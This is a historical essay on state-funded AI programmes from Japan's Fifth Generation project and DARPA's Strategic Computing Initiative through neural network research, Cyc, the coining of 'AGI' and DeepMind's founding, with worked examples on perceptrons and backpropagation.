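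Few programmers learned KL1. Until KLIC appeared, programmers could hardly use it for large programs without an ICOT machine. ICOT began giving its software away in August 1992, and by the end of 1994 just over 2,100 people had downloaded some of it. Dozens of universities used KLIC for teaching. That was poor uptake for the intended foundation of 1990s computing, though respectable for a research language.

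Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli computer scientist whose own language had influenced KL1, also blamed the way the applications were developed. He had hoped that by 1992 the superiority of logic programming would be beyond doubt. In Shapiro (1992), *Report*, he writes that the applications proved the approach practical but not superior, partly because the hardware schedule left little time for them, and mostly because ICOT developed them in "an artificial setup", away from anyone who needed them. This explanation probably understates the technology's own limitations. Expert systems companies had plenty of customers with real needs, but they still found that writing down knowledge as rules was slow and expensive, and faster inference did not help with that.

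A committee that MITI set up to assess the results rated them highly as scholarship. It also concluded, in Uchida's summary, that they were too far from the market's needs for companies to commercialise within a few years.

### Two verdicts

The New York Times published the harshest well-known judgment of the project on 5 June 1992, under the headline "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation". Watkins reproduces the story in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The newspaper reported that the project was "fizzling to a close", having missed many of its goals and produced nothing that Japan's computer industry wanted. It argued that the approach had seemed wise in 1982, but that the industry had since changed direction and Japan's famous persistence had become a liability. Fuchi replied with some humour that critics had called the project reckless ten years earlier and now complained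 "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

Participants saw it differently. Shapiro, Warren and colleagues (1993), *The Fifth Generation Project*, published in the March 1993 Communications of the ACM, is a long set of reflections by nine of them, including Fuchi, Furukawa, Ueda and Kowalski. Elsewhere, Furukawa had recently called the project a success, and Shapiro thought that it had fully achieved its aims of building an integrated system and raising Japan's standing. Tick (1992), *ICOT Evaluation Report*, by Evan Tick, an American who had worked at ICOT, reports that most foreign researchers considered the vision a great success and the lack of competitive hardware the main failure.

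These witnesses had careers in logic programming, so one should discount their enthusiasm a little. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, a collaborator since 1986, was more useful because he asked specific questions. His *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project* concludes that a whole computing system could be built on logic programming. It also concludes that special hardware gave knowledge-based programs no advantage over general-purpose hardware, and that the systems were not so much easier to use that people would switch at once. It answers "Absolutely yes" to the question of whether Japan had gained new visibility in computer science.

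Stevens thought the two camps were judging the project by different standards because nobody had ever settled whether it was basic research or development. Basic research that gets a negative answer has still succeeded, while a development project that yields no product has failed. He has a point, but MITI was largely responsible for the confusion. Its plan justified the project by what the machines would do for farming, services, energy use and an ageing population, so readers could reasonably expect more than papers and a theorem prover.

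### After 1992

MITI wound the project down over several years. It first extended the ten-year plan by a year for evaluation and improvements, then paid for a two-year follow-on whose main job was to move the software to ordinary computers. Uchida gives the figures:

| Fiscal year | Budget | ICOT staff | Staff at contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | ¥7.2 billion | 90 | 500 |
| 1992 | ¥3.6 billion | 60 | 200 |
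| 1993 | ¥1.3 billion | 40 | 50 |
| 1994 | ¥1.3 billion | 40 | 50 |

ICOT closed in March 1995. A small successor group continued some activity until fiscal 1998, according to the *FGCS Digital Archive*. By then, about thirty of the researchers had moved to major universities. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* lists two of the machines as preserved at the National Science Museum in Tokyo.

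MITI had meanwhile started another programme, Real World Computing, which included work on neural networks. Stevens wondered whether it was a retreat from risk, but in 2026 it looks more like a sensible switch to a different bet, because it moved some of Japan's public money from handwritten logic towards the family of methods AI now depends on.

The Fifth Generation project ran a year past its planned term and spent its budget, so "abandoned" is the wrong word for it. In 1984, Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the project went nowhere and the Japanese government immediately got out of computing. The government stayed in, and the project's spending peaked in 1991, four years after Symbolics' revenue began to fall. "Abandoned" better describes the project's goal. In 1992, ICOT's *Aim of the Project* described the undertaking as combining knowledge processing with parallel processing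 by means of logic programming, and no longer mentioned human intelligence. The plan to reach intelligent machines mainly through logic programming failed, but Japanese state support for ambitious computing continued.

### What a patient state can and cannot do

The Fifth Generation programme missed its largest aims even though MITI did not withdraw its funding. Critics of inevitability often treat the withdrawal of money as the main danger to an AI programme, but continued funding helps only if the method can reach the goal, and ICOT had fixed its method at the start. Another foreign assessment, *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, blames a framework better suited to industrial development, which largely set the duration, phases, milestones and hardware of ten years' basic research in advance. ICOT did change course once, from Prolog to KL1, but it went on designing special processors as the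 case for them weakened.

Stevens concluded that government-backed consortia may be unable to judge the market over long periods and should keep joint projects with industry short. The first point is true, but it applies to private companies too. Symbolics, which was privately funded, misjudged the same market, but it learned of its mistake within a couple of years because customers didn't buy. ICOT had no customers to provide that signal. A short project would have limited the damage from a wrong choice, but it would also have ruled out work whose value takes twenty years to appear, such as IBM's statistical methods for speech.

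The case bears most directly on the argument from competition. A country that ignored Japan's plan would have lost very little, because Japan was not close to achieving its goals, although Feigenbaum and McCorduck had presented the plan as a race that no rich country could sit out. This undermines the claim that a rival's commitment makes a technology inevitable. It is less effective as evidence against the weaker claim that fear of a rival sustains funding, since governments in Washington, London and Brussels had to decide how to respond in 1982 and 1983, long before anyone could know that the Japanese machines would disappoint.

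## The US Strategic Computing Initiative and Europe's programmes, 1983–1993

The United States, Britain and the European Community all responded to Japan's Fifth Generation project with large public programmes. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 trying to build intelligent machines for the armed forces, but it produced fast computers instead.

### Japan as a reason to spend

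Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, proposed the US programme in September 1982. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that he justified its cost by competition with Japan. Kahn noted that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology. Japan had already overtaken American makers of memory chips, and he called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history but later withdrew its funding, and they never got full access to the agency's records. Feigenbaum campaigned for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future" (quoted by Haigh in *Communications of the ACM*).

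Alarm about Japan was only one cause of the Strategic Computing Initiative. Kahn already believed that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and President Reagan's military build-up made money available. In Kahn's draft of May 1983, the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the main threat. But Japan alarmed many in Congress more, and researchers were glad to use that alarm to fund work they already wanted to do.

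Britain launched its Alvey programme in 1983 with £350 million of public and industrial money for chips, software, knowledge-based systems and better ways for people to use computers. Alvey restored British AI funding after the lull following the Lighthill report, but it got no money for a second phase. The European Community's ESPRIT programme began in 1984 with 1.5 billion ecus (the unit of account that preceded the euro) for five years, half of it from the participants. ESPRIT covered information technology in general, including AI, and continued through further phases into the 1990s.

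### The plan's logic

Kahn drew the American plan as a pyramid. Better chips would make parallel computers possible. Those computers would run expert systems, vision and speech programs, and these in turn would make military machines intelligent. Kahn wanted to fund the lower levels and see what they made possible. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would pay only for definite products, so the plan promised three. Each, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, was meant to appeal to one of the armed services:

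- The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV), for the army, would drive itself 50 kilometres across country on reconnaissance, at up to 60 km/h.
- The Pilot's Associate, for the air force, would monitor a fighter aircraft's systems and advise its pilot on tactics.
- A battle management system, for the navy, would assess threats and suggest plans.

The planners estimated what each product would require from the levels below it. By their estimate, the ALV's vision alone would need 10 to 100 billion computer instructions a second, while the machines of 1983 could execute 30 to 40 million. The ALV would also need an expert system with about 6,500 rules, firing 7,000 of them a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and fired 50 to 100 a second.

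The underlying assumption, according to Haigh, was that existing methods in expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and only needed better hardware. It failed most clearly for expert systems. DARPA paid Teknowledge and IntelliCorp to build general-purpose shells, but neither produced one that the military projects could use. Hardware improved enormously, but as in Japan, this did not make the rules for expert systems any easier to write. By 1988 the Connection Machine CM2, a parallel computer that DARPA had backed, sustained 2 to 10 billion arithmetic operations a second on large problems.

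The timetable was also wrong. In August 1984, DARPA hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build the ALV, but most of the researchers who were supposed to invent its vision system did not get contracts until 1985 or later, so Martin Marietta had to start with what it could buy.

### How the ALV found a road

The ALV was a fibreglass box on eight wheels, 14 feet long and 10 feet high, with a colour video camera on top. It found its way along a road roughly as follows:

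1. The computer reduced the colour of each point in the camera's image to two numbers, and used a simple formula to decide whether the point was road or not.
2. It traced the edges of the road area, calculated points along the centre and placed them on a map of the ground ahead.
3. It compared this map with earlier ones. If the new map was missing or implausible, the computer made one up from stored data.
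4. It plotted a path through the centre points, compared the path with the vehicle's position and heading, and corrected the steering.

The formula in the first step was a linear discriminant, which amounts to drawing a straight line on a graph of the two colour numbers and classifying everything on one side of it as road. Suppose, with invented numbers, that grey asphalt has 100 for red and 110 for blue, while brown dirt has 140 for red and 90 for blue. The rule "road if blue is greater than red" separates them. But when a truck drops dirt on the asphalt, that patch of road has the dirt's colour numbers, so the rule misclassifies it as not road.

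In practice, dirt on the road, shadows, fresh repairs and low autumn sun glinting off pebbles in the tarmac all confused the ALV. According to the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), engineers had to retune the formula by hand for different roads and conditions. After finding the road's edges, the computer also had to work out where they lay on the ground. One program assumed that the ground was flat, another coped with hills but not bends, and a third handled both but ran too slowly to use.

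The ALV detected obstacles by scanning the ground ahead with a laser that measured distances up to 20 metres. The software modelled the ground as a flat plane and treated any cluster of points well above it as an obstacle. This worked on level roads, but in open country the ground rarely matched the plane, and a bush that the vehicle could have flattened looked much like a rock in the scan.

### Speeds, distances and the end of the ALV

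The ALV first drove in public in May 1985, before an audience that Lockheed Martin, Martin Marietta's successor, puts at 80 military and academic officials. DARPA's main targets and the vehicle's results were:

| Date | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | About 1 km of paved road, at least 75% of it steered by vision | 1,016 m at 3.5 km/h, 86% of it steered by vision |
| 1986 | 5 km of road at up to 20 km/h, avoiding obstacles | 4 km at 10 km/h; obstacle avoidance postponed to 1987 |
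| From August 1987 | Cross-country at up to 5 km/h | 3.5–5 km/h; completed about 75% of runs |
| November 1987 | Top speed of 20 km/h and average of 10 km/h on roads | Top speed of 20 km/h, average of 14 km/h; avoided plastic bins at up to 8 km/h |
| 1990 | 80 km/h on roads | DARPA had cancelled the project |

The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) did run, unlike the vehicles in Drew McDermott's worst case of 1984, and it had mostly caught up with its schedule when DARPA gave up on it. On 6 November 1987, the day after its best demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University complained that it was "too much demo-driven" and that Martin Marietta spent much of its effort looking for existing techniques that would get it through the next test. Kanade's university was building a rival vehicle, but the evidence supports him.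 The engineers chose cross-country routes with no obstacles too small for the ALV to detect, so even the successful runs were little evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar ground.

DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and kept the Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) as a test bed for researchers, though few of them wanted it. The test bed would have cost $3 million to $4 million a year. The army, the intended customer, had no requirement for robotic combat vehicles, and one officer objected that the ALV was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the ALV in April 1988.

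### Cuts, new managers and a new goal

By then the whole programme was short of money. Roland and Shiman give these figures:

| Fiscal year | Original plan | Actual funding |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $95 million | $68.2 million |
| 1986 | $150 million | $104 million |
| 1987 | $150 million | $102.3 million |
| 1988 | $150 million | $132 million |

The 1986 figure excludes $12 million that Congress reserved for a computing centre at Syracuse University. Over the four years the programme got about a quarter less than planned. The 1985 shortfall arose largely because some chip research was moved to Reagan's missile defence programme. The 1986 cuts came mainly from Congress's efforts to reduce the federal deficit, including the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which imposed automatic spending cuts. DARPA's combined computing budget fell from $244.5 million in January 1986 to $169.4 million in July. Few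 of the projects had run long enough for anyone to judge them, so these early cuts were not a judgement on AI.

The next cuts came under Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University who took over DARPA's computing office in late 1987. Kahn and Cooper had both left in 1985. Schwartz thought AI was possible in principle but lacked both computing power and fundamental ideas, and he compared the quest for it to rowing to the moon. He preferred to wait for a promising technology and then back it. His office's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989.

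Researchers at Carnegie Mellon recalled that when they showed Schwartz three years of measured progress, he said he saw no new ideas. He had designed part of a parallel computer, so he was hardly neutral between AI and hardware. But he cut selectively, reducing funding for expert systems while raising it for speech recognition and Carnegie Mellon's vehicle and starting a programme on neural networks. *ARPA and SCI*, an online review of Roland and Shiman's book, likewise concludes that many of the goals were premature. Expert systems later contributed little to AI, which supports that judgment.

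Schwartz chose parallel computing. Stephen Squires, who managed that work, had increasingly turned from intelligent machines to a computer that could do a trillion operations a second. Officials across the government were planning a high-performance computing programme for science and engineering, and DARPA moved its parallel computing work into it. For fiscal 1992 the White House requested $638 million for high-performance computing across all agencies, $149 million more than the year before. Strategic Computing published no annual report after 1988 and formally ended on 30 June 1993. DARPA, the sponsor, did much of the renaming that McDermott had imagined researchers hastily doing after a collapse.

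DARPA cut its AI funding even though rivalry with Japan continued. The government's 1987 strategy for high-performance computing warned that the Japanese and Europeans were threatening the American lead, and by 1989, as the Cold War ended, many Americans considered Japan a greater threat than the Soviet Union. Competition between states had helped to secure funding for machine intelligence, but it could not sustain that funding once results disappointed and managers saw a better way to compete. This weakens the argument that an arms race makes AGI inevitable, because a government that fears a rival has a reason to fund whatever it thinks will keep it ahead, which may not be AGI.

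### What survived

Of the three promised products, the navy's did best. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, an expert system that tracked the readiness of ships took 90 minutes to do work that usually took the staff 15 hours. Its developers had tested each version with the people who would use it. The Pilot's Associate performed well in a 1988 demonstration, but DARPA then demanded a product ready for existing aircraft, and the engineers switched to less risky technology. An air force scientist on the project said the cockpit displays in the final version, shown in 1992, were "anything but intelligent or intuitive".

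Speech recognition made steadier progress. In January 1986 a Carnegie Mellon system recognised 250 words of continuous speech from any speaker, and by 1987 it handled 1,000 words with 95 per cent accuracy. Roland and Shiman judge that the speech and language programmes met or exceeded the goals set in 1983.

The most celebrated survivor is DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which helped the US military plan troop and supply movements in the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim, without vouching for it, that DART's contribution to the war justified everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. In a popular version, DART saved billions and repaid all of DARPA's investment in AI. The smaller claim is plausible. The programme's AI research cost roughly $20 million a year in the mid-1980s, which suggests about $200 million over the decade, and a modest improvement in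 the logistics of so large a war could have been worth that much. No one should rely on the larger claim without a published calculation of the savings.

Carnegie Mellon's vehicle, Navlab, mattered most to later AI. It began as a Chevrolet van with room for computers and graduate students, and in early tests it moved at 10 centimetres a second. Its developers did not have to give demonstrations every few months, so they could try risky ideas. One was ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer by watching a person drive, so nobody had to write rules about features such as the colour of asphalt. According to the National Research Council, ALVINN had driven on roads at more than 80 km/h by 1991.

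ALVINN reached DARPA's 1990 target speed for the ALV a year late, though it only steered and so did not do everything planned for the vehicle. It used a method that Strategic Computing had discounted, and far less computing power than the planners had thought vision would need. The best systems of about 1989 ran at around 100 million instructions a second, 1 per cent of the planners' lowest estimate. Road-following seems to have needed a way to learn from examples more than it needed the giant computer at the centre of the plan.

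DARPA resumed work on autonomous vehicles with the army in the early 1990s, and Carnegie Mellon had built five Navlabs by 1995. In 2007 a Carnegie Mellon team won DARPA's Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars through mock city traffic. The team's technical director, Chris Urmson, later led the Google project that became Waymo, which now carries paying passengers in driverless cars.

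## Neural networks and the goal of general AI outside the mainstream, 1969–2012

ALVINN, which learned to steer Carnegie Mellon's van, was a neural network, a type of system that most AI researchers had given up on twenty years earlier. Neural networks lost nearly all their support in the late 1960s, regained support in the 1980s and lost much of it again in the 1990s. Over the same decades, mainstream AI gradually dropped the aim of building a general intelligence. Small groups kept working on neural networks and on general intelligence, usually separately, until a London start-up called DeepMind combined the two.

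### Why one layer is not enough

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, built the most famous early neural network, the Mark I Perceptron, in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. Its camera had 400 light sensors, which were connected to 512 intermediate units, and these were connected to eight outputs. Only the last set of connections could learn, so researchers call it a single-layer network.

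Each output unit multiplies every signal it receives by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. When the answer is wrong, the machine adjusts the weights slightly to bring the output closer to the right answer. Rosenblatt proved that this procedure finds suitable weights after a finite number of corrections, if such weights exist.

For some simple tasks they do not. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1. To make it fire only when both are 1, give both connections a weight of 1 and set the threshold at 1.5. But suppose it should fire when exactly one input is 1, a function that logicians call "exclusive-or". With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and threshold $\theta$, each case puts a condition on the weights:

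| Input 1 | Input 2 | Right answer | Condition for one layer | Total with a hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 \le \theta$ | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | $w_1 > \theta$ | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $w_2 > \theta$ | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$ | 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is at least 0, $w_1 + w_2$ also exceeds $\theta$, which contradicts the last row. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any.

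One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, gives an example in which this "hidden" unit fires only when both inputs are 1, and sends −2 to the output. The inputs also connect directly to the output with weights of 1, and the output's threshold is 0.5. The table's last column shows that the total passes the threshold only when exactly one input is 1.

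Researchers knew this by 1961, but they had no reliable way for a network to *learn* the weights of its hidden units. They could compare the network's output with the right answer, but they couldn't tell what a hidden unit should have done.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, their study of these machines, in 1969. They thought a perceptron was worth having only if each intermediate unit needed to look at just a small part of the image, however large the image grew. They then proved that some tasks break this condition. At least one unit must look at every point to tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even, a task that extends exclusive-or to many inputs. To tell whether a shape is all in one piece, at least one unit must look at more and more points, without limit, as the image grows. An ordinary computer program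 does both tasks easily.

These theorems still hold, but they do not cover networks that train several layers. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that extending perceptrons in this way would be "sterile", and they called testing that judgement an important research problem. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt, objected that they had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the final structure. He added that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. That is a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but a poor defence of its usefulness as a machine.

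In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admits that there was "some hostility" behind the research in *Perceptrons*, and that the book demonstrated much less than people read into it. People still misread it. In *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, for example, Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025) write that the book argued neural networks would never be useful for real-world tasks, and they add that the first AI winter followed.

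That story is too simple, because by Olazaran's account two of the three main American groups had left the field about three years before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had repeatedly tried and failed to train networks with several layers. Around 1965 Widrow turned to antennas and telephone equipment, where the group's learning rule for a single unit worked very well. The group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money in 1966 and moved to symbolic AI.

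Rosenblatt carried on, but could not find a large sponsor. Marvin Denicoff, a former official of the navy's research office, recalled that the office could offer grants of $40,000 to $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA had chosen symbolic AI. After Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, a Cornell colleague blamed the Mansfield Amendment for the loss of grants. But Denicoff was sure that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before *Perceptrons* appeared, and therefore before the amendment.

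Neural network research was no longer thriving when Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. The book had more effect afterwards, when it gave students and sponsors a respectable reason not to return to the field. Only scattered individuals worked on neural networks in the 1970s.

### Training the hidden layers

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) showed how to train the hidden units. In a single backward pass, backpropagation works out the effect of changing each weight. One obvious alternative is to change one weight slightly, run the network again and keep the change if the answers improve. Hinton's slides *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute* call this inefficient, since a network with a million weights would need a million trials to adjust each weight once.

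Take a chain with one input, one hidden unit and one output. The input is 1, the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 0.4. Each unit passes on what it receives, so the hidden unit has the value 0.5 and the output is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Suppose the right answer is 1.

1. The output is too low by 0.8.
2. Raising the second weight raises the output in proportion to the hidden unit's value, so that weight gets a push of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.
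3. The error travels back through the second weight, which makes the hidden unit responsible for 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 of it. The input is 1, so the first weight gets a push of 0.32.
4. The computer moves each weight by, say, half its push. The weights become 0.66 and 0.6, and the output rises to 0.396.

Repeating these steps brings the output closer to 1. The third step supplies what researchers in the 1960s had lacked, a measure of how wrong a hidden unit is. In general, the method changes each weight $w$ by

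$$\Delta w = -\eta \frac{\partial E}{\partial w},$$

where $E$ measures the network's error and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Real networks also pass each unit's total through a smooth curve, because extra layers of plain multiplication would add nothing. Rosenblatt's units switched abruptly from off to on, so a small change in a weight usually had no effect that a computer could trace back.

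According to Rumelhart and colleagues, a neural network's hidden units come to represent important features of the task without anyone specifying them. In an expert system, a knowledge engineer had to specify those features.

Papert was unimpressed. A network trained in this way took 2,232 repetitions to learn exclusive-or, which is 558 passes through the four-row table. Papert and Minsky warned that all the evidence came from toy problems and that performance might collapse on realistically sized tasks. Nobody could refute them in 1988, and the results were mixed for the next twenty years.

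### Other departments and a bank's cheques

Most of the neural network revival took place in other fields, because computer scientists had come to define AI as the manipulation of symbols. David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams worked at the University of California, San Diego's Institute for Cognitive Science. Geoffrey Hinton, then at Carnegie Mellon, had trained in psychology as well as AI. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that engineering schools did much of the work on pattern recognition, and that the neural network specialists at Manchester University came from electrical engineering and physics. Neural network researchers had their own conference from 1987, Neural Information Processing Systems, which by the 2010s was much larger than the main American AI meeting.

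Separation from AI had advantages for neural network researchers. Those who had never depended on the AI label had less to lose when it became an embarrassment around 1990, and DARPA was starting a neural network programme just as it cut back on expert systems.

Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, produced the first prominent commercial success for neural networks. From the mid-1980s its researchers trained networks to read handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service, which wanted machines to read ZIP codes. Yann LeCun developed convolutional networks, which slide one small set of weights across the image. A network that learns to recognise a stroke in one corner can then recognise it anywhere, and it has far fewer weights to learn. In 1996 NCR built the technology into machines that read cheques for banks.

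Lighthill had thought that reading handwriting was out of reach, but a neural network now did part of it commercially. The method still fell out of fashion. Hinton concedes in his slides that other learning methods worked better on the modest datasets then available, and that neural networks were "wiped out again". For much of the 1990s and 2000s, he told the BBC in *Vector Institute is just the latest in Canada's AI expansion*, "the approach that I thought was the right approach was regarded as silly".

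### Ten students in Toronto

Hinton had moved to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he opposed the "Star Wars" missile defence programme, which was paying American computer scientists. Another reason was a fellowship from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a mostly publicly funded body. Canada's science research council also funded work in Toronto.

In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which received about $10 million over ten years. Mel Silverman, a physician, recommended it when most computer scientists thought the idea was hopeless. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) lists LeCun among the early members and reports that the programme's first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants. Ilya Sutskever,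 later a co-founder of OpenAI, told Toronto Life that about ten students worked in Hinton's laboratory in the early 2000s and that they were "outsiders".

The results began to change in 2009, when Hinton and two graduate students spent a summer applying neural networks to speech at Microsoft. Within months they matched a system the company had worked on for more than a decade.

Three years later Hinton, Sutskever and another student, Alex Krizhevsky, entered a contest based on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Programs had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each picture. The Toronto network's guesses missed the right label 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million weights, which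 they trained on 1.3 million images in under a week, using two graphics cards of a kind sold for video games. Its design came from LeCun's convolutional networks and its training method was backpropagation, both more than twenty years old.

### People or hardware

Hinton best summarised the case for computers and data in the slides, where he wrote that from 2009 to 2015 deep networks worked "amazingly well" given a lot of data, a lot of computing power and "a few technical tricks". Nobody could have achieved the Toronto result in 1995, when no such collection of images existed and the computation would have been prohibitively expensive. Other groups were close behind. Haigh notes that neural networks won contests to recognise traffic signs and to screen molecules for possible drugs at about the same time, and one of the strongest groups, under Jürgen Schmidhuber, worked in Lugano, Switzerland.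 Backpropagation did not depend on one discoverer either. Paul Werbos described it in a 1974 Harvard thesis, and LeCun published a version in 1985.

But every team in the 2012 contest could use the same photographs and buy the same graphics cards. The other teams still relied on hand-designed features, and they lost by more than ten percentage points. Microsoft in 2009 presumably had more computers and more recordings than a professor with two students. In both cases the newcomers brought experience with a method that hardly anyone else had learned. Even ImageNet depended on one researcher's persistence, because Fei-Fei Li began building it when most of the field was trying to improve programs and saw little point in a larger set of pictures.

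Papert supplies further evidence, though he meant it as a criticism. He did not believe that better computers explained the revival of the 1980s, since its demonstrations ran on small machines and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". If he was right, hardware did not delay the move from one layer to several. Too few people were working on the problem, and those who were, such as Werbos, had trouble getting noticed.

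The shortage of researchers therefore probably mattered more between 1969 and 1986, and the shortage of data and computing power mattered more after about 1990. By 2012 anyone with a good reason to try a large network could have succeeded, and without the Canadian programme somebody else would most likely have done so within a few years. CIFAR and Hinton both have an interest in giving Canadian public funding much of the credit, but they are probably right that it made the breakthrough happen earlier and decided who would be in demand afterwards.

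### The mainstream lowers its aim

Few of these researchers said much about general intelligence, and mainstream AI had stopped promising it. Haigh's article *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, traces the change through textbooks. A 1963 anthology opened with Alan Turing's paper on whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook gave the field's goals as making computers more useful and understanding the principles behind intelligence. The goal of building a machine with broad human abilities disappeared from the books once the early predictions proved embarrassing.

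Rodney Brooks, a robot builder who later ran MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1991, "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more." He thought the field had retreated into specialised subproblems, and proposed to start instead with robots as simple as insects and work upwards. But iRobot, the company he founded with students, succeeded commercially in a specialised subproblem, and had sold millions of robotic vacuum cleaners by the early 2000s.

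Researchers had sensible reasons to retreat from general AI to narrow problems, which have clear tests and which a researcher can finish within the length of a grant. This retreat was closer to a derailment than anything that happened to neural networks, because the field changed its goal while its grants, courses and conferences continued.

### Cyc

Doug Lenat kept pursuing general AI. Expert systems had no common sense, so in 1984 he set out to write it down in a program called Cyc. Cyc was meant to hold the everyday facts that an encyclopedia leaves out because every reader knows them, such as that dead people do not go shopping. Lenat expected that after about 2,000 person-years of work, Cyc would contain enough of them to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers.

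Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium of American companies formed to counter Japan, gave Lenat over $500 million and a staff of 400 researchers. These figures are hard to believe for Cyc alone. Four hundred researchers would have supplied all 2,000 person-years by 1989, but Cyc was still far from finished when it left MCC in 1994. MCC also worked on chip packaging, software and computer design, and the figures look much more like the budget and staff of the whole consortium over its first decade, so Cyc's share must have been far smaller.

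A private company took Cyc over in 1994, and it has since grown to 30 million rules. It found some paying customers but never became able to educate itself. Haigh suggests that one reason was that so large a body of knowledge could not be kept consistent. Lenat worked on Cyc for almost forty years, until his death in 2023. Like Japan's Fifth Generation project, Cyc had patient backers, but its method could not reach the goal.

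### A new name for the old goal

Mark Gubrud, a physics student at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on how nanotechnology might upset the military balance, but hardly anyone noticed the phrase. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can do essentially any industrial or military job that needs human intelligence.

People who wanted to build general AI had little to do with universities. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician, co-founded a New York company called Webmind in the late 1990s. Its founders hoped that a mind would emerge from many small programs working on one another's results, and meanwhile the company tried to sell tools for predicting markets and sorting text. Webmind closed in 2001, after the dot-com crash cut off its funding. Goertzel and some colleagues then started a smaller company, Novamente, which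 continued the work and funded itself partly through consulting, but neither company came close to building AGI.

In 2000 Marcus Hutter, who worked at Schmidhuber's institute in Lugano, gave a mathematical definition of an ideal agent called AIXI. It considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. AIXI would learn to do well in a very wide range of environments, but no real computer can run it, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general way to tell which of them will ever produce an answer. It gave researchers their first precise statement of what a general intelligence would do.

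Also in 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute with two donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original goal was to build a superintelligence as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky soon decided that an unsafe superintelligence could be a disaster, and the institute shifted its focus to that danger. From 2006 it held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with support from the investor Peter Thiel.

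Around 2002, Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin and wanted a title that would distinguish its subject from ordinary AI. Shane Legg, who had worked at Webmind, suggested "artificial general intelligence", apparently without knowing of Gubrud's paper, which had already used the term. The book came out in 2007, and the first AGI conference took place in Memphis in March 2008. Established AI researchers mostly ignored the book and the conference.

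### DeepMind

Legg completed a doctorate under Hutter and then went to University College London, where Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer, was doing research in neuroscience. In 2010 the two founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman and said openly that they intended to build a general intelligence. They had no product, so they looked for an investor who already cared about the goal. They approached Thiel through that year's Singularity Summit, and his firm, Founders Fund, invested roughly $2 million. Other early backers included Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worried about the dangers of AI.

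DeepMind trained deep networks to play Atari video games by trial and error, using the score as the only measure of success. Google bought the company in 2014. The Communications of the ACM column credits Legg with making "AGI" a popular term, and describes talk of AGI as a revival of the early dream that AI researchers had gradually abandoned.

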